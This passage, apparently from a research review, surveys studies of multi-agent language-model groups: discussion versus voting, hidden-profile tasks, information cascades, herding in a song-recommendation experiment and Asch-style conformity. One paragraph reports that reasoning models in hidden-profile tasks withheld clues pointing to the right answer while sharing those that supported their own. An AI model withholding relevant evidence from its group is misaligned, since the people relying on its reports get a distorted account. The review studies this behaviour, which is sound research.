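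Take the participant with weights of 3 and 2 again, and a peer who is right with probability 0.6. Suppose the peer is more confident when it is right, so a right answer adds 2 to the participant's weights and a wrong one adds 1. The expected belief is then

$$0.6\times\frac{5}{7}+0.4\times\frac{3}{6}\approx0.629.$$

Expected belief falls to 0.571 if the peer is more confident when it is wrong and the added weights are swapped, and stays at 0.6 if the peer is equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

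Models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models with rewards for correct answers and for confidence that matched the models' accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues also tried starting discussions with more varied answers. The model wrote ten answers, and a program chose five with as many different ones as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%. But this method can discard right answers. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. The program will keep all three wrong answers and only two right ones, turning a large majority into a minority. Their proof that variety helps assumes that discussions are at least as likely to succeed when they start with more distinct answers. In their data, the correlation between variety and the gain from discussion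 was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

The table shows the average accuracy on six sets of questions for groups of five copies.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary discussion | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Discussion starting with varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Discussion with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
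| Both changes | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Copies of one model can therefore benefit from a different form of discussion. But the comparison favours the new methods, because choosing varied answers requires ten answers instead of five, and the models that stated their confidence had extra training. A vote among the trained models without discussion would show how much of the gain came from training alone. Confidence also seems to have helped. Models that started with varied answers and had similar training, but without the reward for accurate confidence, averaged 74.0% and 70.0%.

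### Discussion or more votes?

Discussion uses more computation than a single vote by the same models, so a fair test should give the vote the same amount, in the form of extra separate answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran such a test with 23 small models, matching the number of answers. They compared a discussion in which three copies of a model each answered three times with a vote on nine separate answers. Across four sets of questions, average accuracy was 80.4% for one model, 84.4% for discussion and 84.8% for the nine-answer vote. Discussion still used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, because the models had to read one another's answers.

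Using different models didn't reverse the result. Across 80 teams of three different models, discussion was 1.04 points less accurate than a vote on nine separate answers from the same models. Discussion did improve on the teams' first answers. In a smaller test of ten mixed teams, the vote was right 84.6% of the time before discussion and 87.2% after one exchange, with no further gain from more rounds. Discussion can therefore appear to help when researchers compare it with the group's first answers, but not when they compare it with a larger number of separate answers.

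Ferreira and colleagues also found that a technical fault can make discussion look worse than it is. In their first comparison using copies of one model, discussion trailed voting by 1.84 points, but some transcripts had grown so long that the models had no room left to answer. When the researchers gave the models more room, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

The same limit can arise whenever reading and reasoning share a fixed number of tokens. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, express the room left for reasoning as

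$$g=W-q-c-(n-1)m,$$

where $W$ is the total, $q$ the length of the question, $c$ a small fixed overhead, $n$ the number of models and $m$ the length of each message. Suppose the total is 2,000 tokens, the question and overhead take 200, and each message takes 300. A model working alone has 1,800 tokens for reasoning, one in a group of three has 1,200, and one in a group of six has only 300.

In 980 comparisons with equal token limits, Nguyen and colleagues found that voting on separate answers matched or beat discussion 93% of the time. Discussion was significantly better in only 0.5% of comparisons. The difference almost disappeared when the limit was generous, so these results mainly count against discussion under tight token limits. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Wunderlich and colleagues in which discussion beat voting when each model had its own context.

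A model can also use extra computation to review its own answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found in *The Cost of Consensus* that discussion among identical small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each model correct its own answer separately, with equal or lower accuracy.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues and Schneider and Schramm compared discussion with the same models' first answers, without giving the alternative an equal computing budget. However, their groups made up of copies of one model also held discussions and didn't improve, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gains of the mixed groups. In the jar study, more separate estimates would probably not have helped much either, because averaging 36 of them already removes most of the random error, and the agreed estimates were still more accurate than that average. The models might have done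 as well by reviewing their own answers for longer, but this remains untested.

### How much does diversity explain?

Discussion seems to be more useful when the models differ. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong majorities among their first answers, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern in panels of judges that had read two models arguing opposite sides. In panels of similar judges, a minority that was right gave up its answer more often than a minority that was wrong corrected itself. In diverse panels, wrong minorities corrected themselves more often than right ones gave up their answer, which can raise the average belief in the right answer. Even so, none of the methods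 they tried for combining several language-model judges significantly improved the panel's accuracy.

Diversity therefore explains only part of the conflict. It explains the difference between mixed groups and groups of copies well in the two studies that found gains, but not why some mixed teams did worse than extra votes. The type of task may explain some of the rest. Most of the negative results come from questions with one right answer, where a vote can discard scattered mistakes completely. The positive results come mainly from estimates, ratings and forecasts, where an average always includes some of each model's error, but a discussion can settle on a value far from that average. No study has compared the two types of task with the same models and equal computation.

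Copies of the same model can also gain a lot from discussion when their task is to find mistakes. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked judges to find the mistaken steps in solutions to 200 difficult mathematics problems. They scored the judges from 0 to 100, rewarding them for finding mistaken steps and for not flagging correct ones. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after discussion, 13 points more than the best of them alone.

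Most of this gain came from combining the judges' findings, because each copy missed many mistakes but different copies found different ones. Simply accepting every fault that any judge reported gave most of the benefit and beat discussion in two of the six panels that Wang and colleagues tested. A majority vote on each step did much worse, because judges often missed a mistake that another had found.

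A cheaper method was to give the three lists of faults to one more copy of the model, which checked and merged them. This scored 80.3 and cost $6.50 for all 200 solutions, compared with $12.35 for discussion.

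## Do models in a group share what only one of them knows?

In most of these experiments, every member of the group had the same information. Discussion can help more when members know different things, because a vote on their separate answers can't combine their facts. Stasser and Titus devised the hidden-profile task in 1985 to test this in human groups. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, but members can identify the right one by combining the facts that each of them alone knows. The members don't know in advance which facts the others lack.

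*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned this into HiddenBench, a test for language models. In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate after heavy rain. All four know seven facts. Three are that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. The other four are that West City's hotels have supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, North Hill's school is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Based on these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

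Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by the driveway. No single fact rules out a route, so the group needs all four. If nobody mentions the dam, for example, West City still looks safe.

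### Results for 15 models

HiddenBench has 65 such tasks, most for groups of four. Li and colleagues tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, with ten discussions per task. They measured accuracy as the share of group members that chose the right option. Groups with divided information averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single models with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro copies did best, reaching 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for that model with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did well alone often did badly in groups.

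These models are now old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran one hidden-profile task. Under the standard conditions, GPT-5.5's votes were all correct and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's were all wrong. Under tighter message limits, GPT-5.5's votes were still all correct with ordinary prompts, but all wrong when the prompts included theories of collaboration. Every accuracy figure they report for this task is a multiple of one third, so each is probably based on very few votes.

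### Longer discussions, larger groups and other prompts

Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to test whether simple changes, such as longer discussions, would help. On three tasks, accuracy was 10.8% after 5 rounds of discussion, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. They suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the uncertainties are large enough that the fall after 15 rounds could be due to chance.

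Prompting the models to be cooperative left accuracy between 20% and 24%. Telling them that others might have different information raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything they knew raised it to 46.7%. GPT-4.1 scored 73.3% on the same tasks when it had all the facts from the start.

Larger groups mostly gained less from discussion. The gain was 34.8 percentage points for groups of three, 25.0 for four, 6.4 for five, 19.7 for six and 0.6 for seven. But the tasks differed between group sizes, and there were only five tasks for each size above four. Larger groups also had more private facts to bring together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of extra members from that of spreading the information more widely.

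Instructing one of the four members to argue against the rest helped some models and hurt others. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Failing to share or failing to use?

A group can fail because nobody states the important facts or because nobody draws the right conclusion from them. To find out which, Li and colleagues compared several procedures on 18 tasks.

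| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra model summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each member's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |

Once all the facts were in the discussion, both models usually found the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the models can use facts that others state, but don't consider what others may know but haven't said. In the transcripts, weaker groups quickly agreed on the option favoured by the facts they all knew, while better groups said when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

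The last procedure in the table is meant to draw out unshared facts without telling members that their information differs. For two rounds, each member states one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each member then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, improved from 4.3% to 74.3%.

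The protocol probably helps, but perhaps less than these figures suggest. Ordinary discussion did far worse on these 18 tasks than in the main test, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% and GPT-4.1 about 34%. Members also had short lists of facts, so stating one or two per round covered much of what they knew. In HiddenBench, the early favourite is wrong by design, so an instruction to doubt it always pushes the group in the right direction. The same instruction could do harm in tasks where the early favourite is usually right.

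*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) gave a small Qwen model notes containing different selections of facts from the HiddenBench benchmark. The model scored 91.3% with only the private facts, about 70% with all the facts and 5.6% with only the shared ones, so any method that favours rarely mentioned facts will look good on this benchmark. In new tasks where the misleading facts were private as often as the helpful ones, keeping the rarest facts was no better than keeping a random selection (64.0% against 64.5%).

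The fall from 91.3% to 70% also means that stating every fact doesn't guarantee a good decision, at least with small models. The models erred partly because they gave extra weight to facts that the notes attributed to several members. In tasks with the usual hidden-profile structure, removing those attributions raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. A meta-judge could make the same mistake if three judges repeat a remark from the summary they have all read and only one reports a fault in an appendix.

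Models may also choose which facts to reveal. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine models that discussed hidden-profile tasks in a format that let each member share at most one private clue per round. Models that reason before answering tended to share clues that supported their current answer and withhold clues that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason first, more often helped its group gather enough evidence, but the group used that evidence less well. A group's accuracy was roughly the product of how often it gathered enough evidence and how often it then answered correctly, so an improvement in one can hide a weakness in the other.

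### Comparison with human groups

Li and colleagues also gave three tasks, including the evacuation, to 24 groups of four people. Each group had 15 minutes to chat online. Each member earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if the whole group was right.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

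People and models had the same facts and options, so comparing the pattern of their results is reasonable. Discussion improved people's results by 26.0 points and models' by 22.5, but both still did much worse than they could with all the facts. The human result fits a long record of research. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that human groups talk much more about common information than about unique information, and are less likely to find the right answer when the information is divided among members.

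It is less clear whether people are better at this than GPT-4.1. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between people's starting accuracy and their accuracy with all the facts, compared with 31% of the same gap for GPT-4.1. But members of a group tend to end up agreeing, so the human sample is closer to 24 independent results than to 96. That gives a margin of error of roughly 20 points, which is larger than the 15-point difference after discussion. The conditions also differed, because the models could write only a sentence or two per turn and had no real money at stake.

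The comparison doesn't extend to the rest of HiddenBench, because Li and colleagues tested no people on the other 62 tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of those. From 200 candidates, Li and colleagues kept the ones that GPT-4.1 answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one member's facts. This selection favours tasks that language models find easy when they have all the facts, and so probably widens the gap between 80.7% and 30.1%. But it can't explain why models fail to share, because it didn't depend on how the discussions went. People might find the same tasks harder or easier, so comparing the models' 30.1% with the human 38.5% would be a mistake.

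### When each judge reads a different part

A long document can create a hidden profile for a panel of judges. Suppose the pipe report is 300 pages long and each judge reads 100. Judge A's part gives the total cost as $40 million, while judge B's part lists street-by-street costs that add up to $60 million. Each part looks sound on its own, so both judges give high scores. No vote, mean or median of those scores can reveal the contradiction. Discussion can reveal it, but only if a judge mentions a cost figure that it has no reason to question.

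Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, work out how much information such scores can lose. One model knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the customer received. Whatever each of them sees, the right probability of a match is 50%. Exchanging these probabilities tells them nothing, while exchanging the connector types settles the question. The loss is

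$$\Delta = H(Y\mid P)-H(Y\mid U),$$

where $H$ is the lowest average log loss that anyone could achieve when predicting the answer $Y$, given either the stated probabilities $P$ or the underlying facts $U$. Here it is $\ln 2 - 0$, or about 0.69, the whole of the uncertainty. In a fuller version of the task, combining the probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and passing on the facts gave 60.

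Sharing only scores loses nothing if the judges' observations are independent once the true answer is fixed, as with three separate sensors on one machine. Scores may therefore be enough when each judge samples the general quality of a different chapter, but not when the fault lies in how the chapters fit together.

Asking a question first can help when the judges can't send each other everything they know. Chu and Shen gave one model an error code and another a manual with 16 or 64 entries, and limited their messages to 64 tokens. The pair was right in all 100 cases when the first model stated the code before the second replied, but in only 74 when the second had to choose entries without knowing the code. The advantage disappeared when a more compact format let the whole manual fit into the message.

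*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested teams whose members each held different information, using real contracts, financial filings, medical papers and code. Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, success was 22.9 points lower when the necessary facts were split across a team than when one model had them all. It fell another 19.9 points when the members had to find those facts in the source text. The second drop isn't due only to teamwork, because a single model reading all the text could also miss facts. The study also used only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts, which favours the single model.

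Other results from Park and colleagues bear on how judges should report what they have read. In the financial problems, a coordinator that questioned members one at a time did worse than a system in which members took turns addressing the whole problem, by 17.8 points when each member had one necessary fact and by 31.4 points when one member had nearly all of them. A narrow question drew out only part of what that member knew. When Park and colleagues replaced the questions with a simple invitation to contribute, the extra loss in the second case disappeared.

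Very short messages also reduce accuracy. Raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success on legal problems from 55.3% to 78.6%, with no further gain at 256. But adding more messages can reduce accuracy too. In one set of tax problems, some members received long texts containing none of the necessary facts. Teams succeeded 21.2% of the time when the final model read everyone's messages, and 68.9% when it didn't see those members' messages. A judge whose chapters contain nothing relevant may therefore do better to say so than to assess the whole report.

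### Can a facilitator help people share?

Two recent trials tested whether a language model can help human groups by guiding their discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose between candidates for a job. Everyone in a group had the same four ratings of each candidate, and each person had two more that nobody else had. A GPT-5 facilitator, which had no access to the ratings, could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members or argue for another candidate when the group agreed quickly.

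The share of groups that chose the right candidate rose from 32.6% without a facilitator to 56.5% with one, whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When the facilitator wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings of the right candidate, compared with 1.7 without one. Writing to members privately did not clearly increase these disclosures, but groups repeated public ratings about half as often for a given amount of discussion.

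Part of the improvement may come from greater agreement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitation made unanimous votes of any kind more common.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found no such benefit in 281 groups of five that chose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator led groups to mention about three more of the 30 facts, but only 23% of these groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help. A human facilitator (30%) and a written reminder to share information (21%) didn't help either, and the differences between the four conditions could all be due to chance.

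These groups often failed to use what they had heard. If they had counted the good and bad points that members mentioned, 63% of the groups with the GPT-4o facilitator would have chosen the best city. Their choices depended most on what members said about the city that everyone had favoured at the start.

Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. In the hiring trial, people knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and they did not all start with the same wrong favourite. In the city trial, everyone's information favoured the same wrong city, and people had to decide how much each fact mattered. The facilitators differed too. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, mainly to encourage people to share what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons, while GPT-5 chose when to step in and could challenge an early consensus. No trial has yet compared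 the two approaches on the same task.

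## When do models copy one another instead of judging for themselves?

Models in a discussion exchange facts and reasons, but sometimes a judge sees only what others chose, such as a list of earlier verdicts or a running count of votes. Those choices are evidence, so following them can be sensible. But if every judge follows the ones before it, a long list of verdicts may contain very few independent judgements.

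### How two verdicts can decide a hundred

Suppose judges assess the pipe report one after another, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Half of all reports are sound, and each judge's own reading points to the right verdict two times in three. A single reading therefore makes the odds 2 to 1 that the verdict it supports is right.

Judge A's reading favours acceptance, so A accepts. B's reading does too, so B also accepts. C's reading favours rejection, but C can infer from the two verdicts what A and B found. The odds that the report is sound are

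$$2\times 2\times\tfrac{1}{2}=2,$$

or 2 to 1, so C should accept against its own reading. C would have accepted whatever it found, which means that its verdict gives D no new information. D is then in the same position as C and should also accept, as should every later judge.

Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described it in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In a cascade, a hundred acceptances in a row provide no more evidence than the first two, which give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

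If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third judge starts afresh (assuming that a judge with evenly balanced evidence follows its own reading). If each reading is right with probability $q$, a long sequence settles on the wrong verdict with probability

$$\frac{(1-q)^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2},$$

which is 20% here. A majority of 101 judges who voted separately would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

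Cascades break easily if judges understand them. When most of a hundred acceptances are copies, all of them together may give odds of only 4 to 1. A judge whose own reading is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so its reading is stronger evidence than the hundred acceptances. A judge that mistakes them for separate opinions will follow them anyway.

### Do models give their own evidence enough weight?

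*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language models form a cascade once the shared belief is strong enough. But the proof covers models that are each paired with a formal rule for updating beliefs, so it doesn't show what models do when they only read a prompt.

In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), nine models received one piece of evidence and the choices of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how often the evidence and each adviser were right. When the evidence and the advisers' choices conflicted but were equally strong, the models followed their own evidence 61% of the time if each source was 70% accurate, 54% if it was 67% accurate, and 40% if it was 55% accurate. They gave the advisers too much weight only at 55% accuracy. Each level of accuracy came with a different story (an investment,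 a diagnosis and a legal case), so the story may have caused some of the difference.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found even less copying. They gave four models a trading game that 32 financial professionals had played in an earlier experiment. Each trader had a private clue about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. The models followed their private clues in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

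This independence wasn't always an advantage, because the models sometimes ignored useful information in the earlier trades. *Steering the Herd* (2025) reports a similar tendency. Its models overreacted to private evidence that contradicted their prior belief, so it took a stronger shared belief to start a cascade.

Models don't always resist outside opinions in finance, though. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) contrasts Hansen and Lee's result with an experiment in which models copied the analysts' ratings given in their prompts. Nobody has tested which behaviour is more common in live markets.

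### Thirteen models and 48 songs

The strongest evidence that models copy one another comes from a new version of the Music Lab experiment. In the original, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. They divided the participants into separate "worlds", and in some of these, participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Showing the counts made the songs' success more unequal. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different worlds.

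Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated this with 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. They ran 168,480 agents, each a separate use of a model with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. An agent saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had 17 worlds:

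- One world of 1,440 agents showed no counts, and so measured the model's independent choices.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents showed how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order (weak influence).
- Eight worlds of 720 agents showed the counts and listed the most recommended songs first (strong influence).

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world moved from the independent choices by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

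$$D=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is song $i$'s share of recommendations in that world and $q_i$ is its share in the independent world. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical.

On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. The ratio fell because ordering the songs by popularity affected people more than it affected the models. Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people.

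These ratios may exaggerate the difference between models and people, and they don't mean that models copy nine or four times as often. Even without counts, the models recommended a narrower range of songs than people downloaded, which left many songs with tiny baseline shares. A song that rises to 20% of recommendations adds about 1.06 to the divergence if its baseline share was 0.1%, but only 0.46 if it was 2%.

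Another measure, the average difference in a song's share between worlds, doesn't depend on the baseline and shows a smaller gap. By that measure, non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were modestly more unpredictable than people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

### Early choices and self-correction

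Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether a song's eventual popularity depended more on the first 30 agents in its world or on its appeal in the independent world. The table shows how each correlates with song shares, which for the first 30 agents are the shares among all later agents.

| Population | Independent appeal, weak | First 30, weak | Independent appeal, strong | First 30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
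| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

A high correlation between the first 30 agents' choices and the final outcome doesn't prove copying, because copies of one model have similar preferences and would choose similarly even without seeing any counts. It is more informative to compare this correlation with the one between the songs' appeal and the outcome. The gap is small for GPT-5 but large for Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where the early choices predicted the outcome almost perfectly and the songs' appeal hardly mattered.

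People's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal over time. Between the first and second halves of the downloads, the rank correlation with independent appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. It rose in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the models, the changes went in both directions and averaged about zero under strong influence. This lack of correction matters most for the models that diverged furthest, since the others had less to correct. The models might also have corrected later if each world had included more than 720 agents.

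More capable models generally diverged less. Under strong influence, divergence had a rank correlation of −0.85 with a general index of capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable model tested, so newer models may herd less on this task.

The comparison with humans is rough, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People could listen to as many real songs by unknown bands as they liked and download them, whereas the models read generated lyrics and had to recommend exactly four songs to others. In the weak-influence condition, people saw a grid and the models saw a list. A fair comparison would give people the same task as the models.

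Because agents chose four songs to read, the result is also hard to apply to a panel. A song that no agent selected couldn't gain recommendations, so the counts affected both which songs the agents read and how they assessed them. If judges all had to read the same report, the counts would affect only their assessments. When agents could read 12 songs, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

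### When every peer gives the same wrong answer

A different kind of experiment suggests that models conform less than people. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length, after actors had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer about 32% of the time.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted this for 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included a text version of the line test, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, it saw the question again, this time with seven supposed participants all giving the same wrong answer.

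The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average. The six models that solved at least 70% of the questions alone switched 10.4% of the time. Models conformed more on tasks that other models found hard. Guessing may explain some of this, because a model that got a hard question right by luck could easily change its answer without being influenced. On the line test, five of the models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more than Asch's participants did.

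When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity fell to 6.7%. But the group was always wrong in this test, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning also makes models ignore good corrections. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested models with both wrong and correct peers. Unanimous wrong peers increased harmful changes of answer much more than unanimous correct peers increased helpful ones. Prompts to reason or reflect didn't reliably reduce the harmful changes while preserving the helpful ones.

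Models also responded differently from people to dissent. In Asch's experiment, one ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. One ally did not significantly change the models' average conformity. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but the smaller ones mostly kept following the wrong answer until the allies approached or formed a majority, which looks more like counting votes than weighing evidence.

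### Does it matter who the peers are?

Soffer and colleagues then labelled the seven peers. For example, they told a Qwen model that it was a Qwen model and that the others were either Qwen or GPT models. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

| Label on the seven peers | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Same model family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
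| Another model family | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Human participants | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Same colour group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The increase in conformity with peers from the same family was statistically significant only when Llama 3.2 3B was excluded. That model conformed far more than the others when the peers had no labels. The fall in conformity with peers from another family was significant when the models answered without reasoning. But an arbitrary division into blue and green groups had an even larger effect, so the models may have been responding to the idea of an outside group rather than to knowledge of other model families.

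A correct dissenter from another family didn't help either. When six peers from the model's own family gave the wrong answer and one GPT model gave the right one, conformity rose to 21.6%. When the model used reasoning, the increase over unlabelled peers was no longer significant. A panel that mixes families to get different opinions may therefore work better if it hides which model gave which verdict.

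### How connections affect a group

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied who sees whose verdicts. Seven agents judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. In some groups, each agent saw two neighbours in a ring. In others, it saw more neighbours or all six of the others. After each round, a program combined an agent's label $y_i$ (0 for true, 1 for false) with its neighbours' labels:

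$$s_i=\frac{\alpha p_iy_i+(1-\alpha)\sum_j p_jy_j}{\alpha p_i+(1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}.$$

Here $p$ is an agent's stated confidence and $\alpha$ is the weight on its own view. If $s_i$ is at least 0.5, the agent's new label is "false". The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Weight on own view ($\alpha$) | Accuracy, two neighbours | Rounds to agree | Accuracy, six neighbours | Rounds to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
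| 0 | 70% | 6.4 | 74% | 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 6.2 | 77% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 5.7 | 82% | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 79% | 5.1 | 85% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 78% | 5.0 | 80% | 2.9 |

A weight of 0.75 usually worked best. At that weight, an agent's own view counts as much as those of three equally confident neighbours, so with six such neighbours it makes up one third of the result ($0.75/(0.75+6\times0.25)$), not three quarters.

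Agents with a weight of 1 aren't independent either, because they still read their neighbours' reports before stating a new view. This probably explains how their groups reached agreement, which they did faster than any others. The experiment therefore can't separate the influence of the formula from that of the text. It also didn't include a vote among agents who saw no reports. Han and colleagues say only that the standard errors were below 0.09, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

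More connections made groups faster and, on average, more accurate, but also produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence. Agreement and confidence in a closely connected group are therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right.

In other groups, six agents reported, directly or through intermediaries, to a central agent that gave the final verdict. When the central agent was GPT-4o, it agreed with 88% of the verdicts from GPT-4o agents and 76% of those from Llama agents. Han and colleagues suggest that it favoured reasoning like its own. But two copies of GPT-4o would often agree without communicating, so shared errors may explain much of the difference.

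Public agreement can also hide private disagreement. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with an assigned private objection often went along with the group in conversation. When asked privately afterwards, agents underestimated opposition, which was actually 80%, by 14 to 38 percentage points. Telling agents to fit in increased conformity by about 14 points, but some conformity remained without that instruction. A private vote after a discussion could reveal these objections.

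### Why the comparisons with people disagree

Models herded more than people in the song experiment but conformed less in the Asch test. One likely reason is that the Asch questions had right answers, which the models had already found on their own, while the song experiment had no correct song to recommend. A model that can work out the right answer again has good reason to reject a wrong one.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) provides good evidence that plausibility matters. Six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, filled a gap in each of ten sentences 100 times. Each model then chose between words after seeing that all the other participants had picked the word it had chosen less often.

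If the model had sometimes used both words itself, ten participants using the less favoured one raised the model's choice of it by an average of 49 percentage points. If the model had never used the participants' word, the increase was 30 points when the word was close in meaning to its favourite and zero when the meaning was very different. Five participants had nearly the same effect as ten. Following the group wasn't necessarily a mistake here, because several words could fit the same sentence.

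Difficulty probably has a similar effect, since a model has less reason to trust its own answer on a hard question. The models in Soffer and colleagues' study conformed more on hard tasks. The nine models that weighed advice against evidence also relied too heavily on the advisers when all the evidence was weak.

When agents can see how often each option has been recommended, a small tendency to copy can have a large effect on the group. Suppose each agent recommends the current leader 13% of the time and otherwise picks one of 48 equally good songs at random. The leader will eventually get about 15% of the recommendations, seven times an equal share, and which song leads will depend on chance. In an Asch test, where each trial starts fresh, the same tendency would look like modest conformity.

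The human benchmarks differ too. Asch's participants had to contradict a room full of people aloud, which put them under social pressure that the models did not face. People in the Music Lab were choosing songs for themselves and had less reason to follow strangers. This difference in human behaviour may partly explain why the models look independent compared with Asch's participants but easily influenced compared with the Music Lab's.

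No study has run both tests on the same models. Hashemi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with scientific papers instead of songs. If the items had known answers and varied in difficulty, that experiment could show how much each explanation contributes.

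## What happens when a judge sees an earlier judge's verdict?

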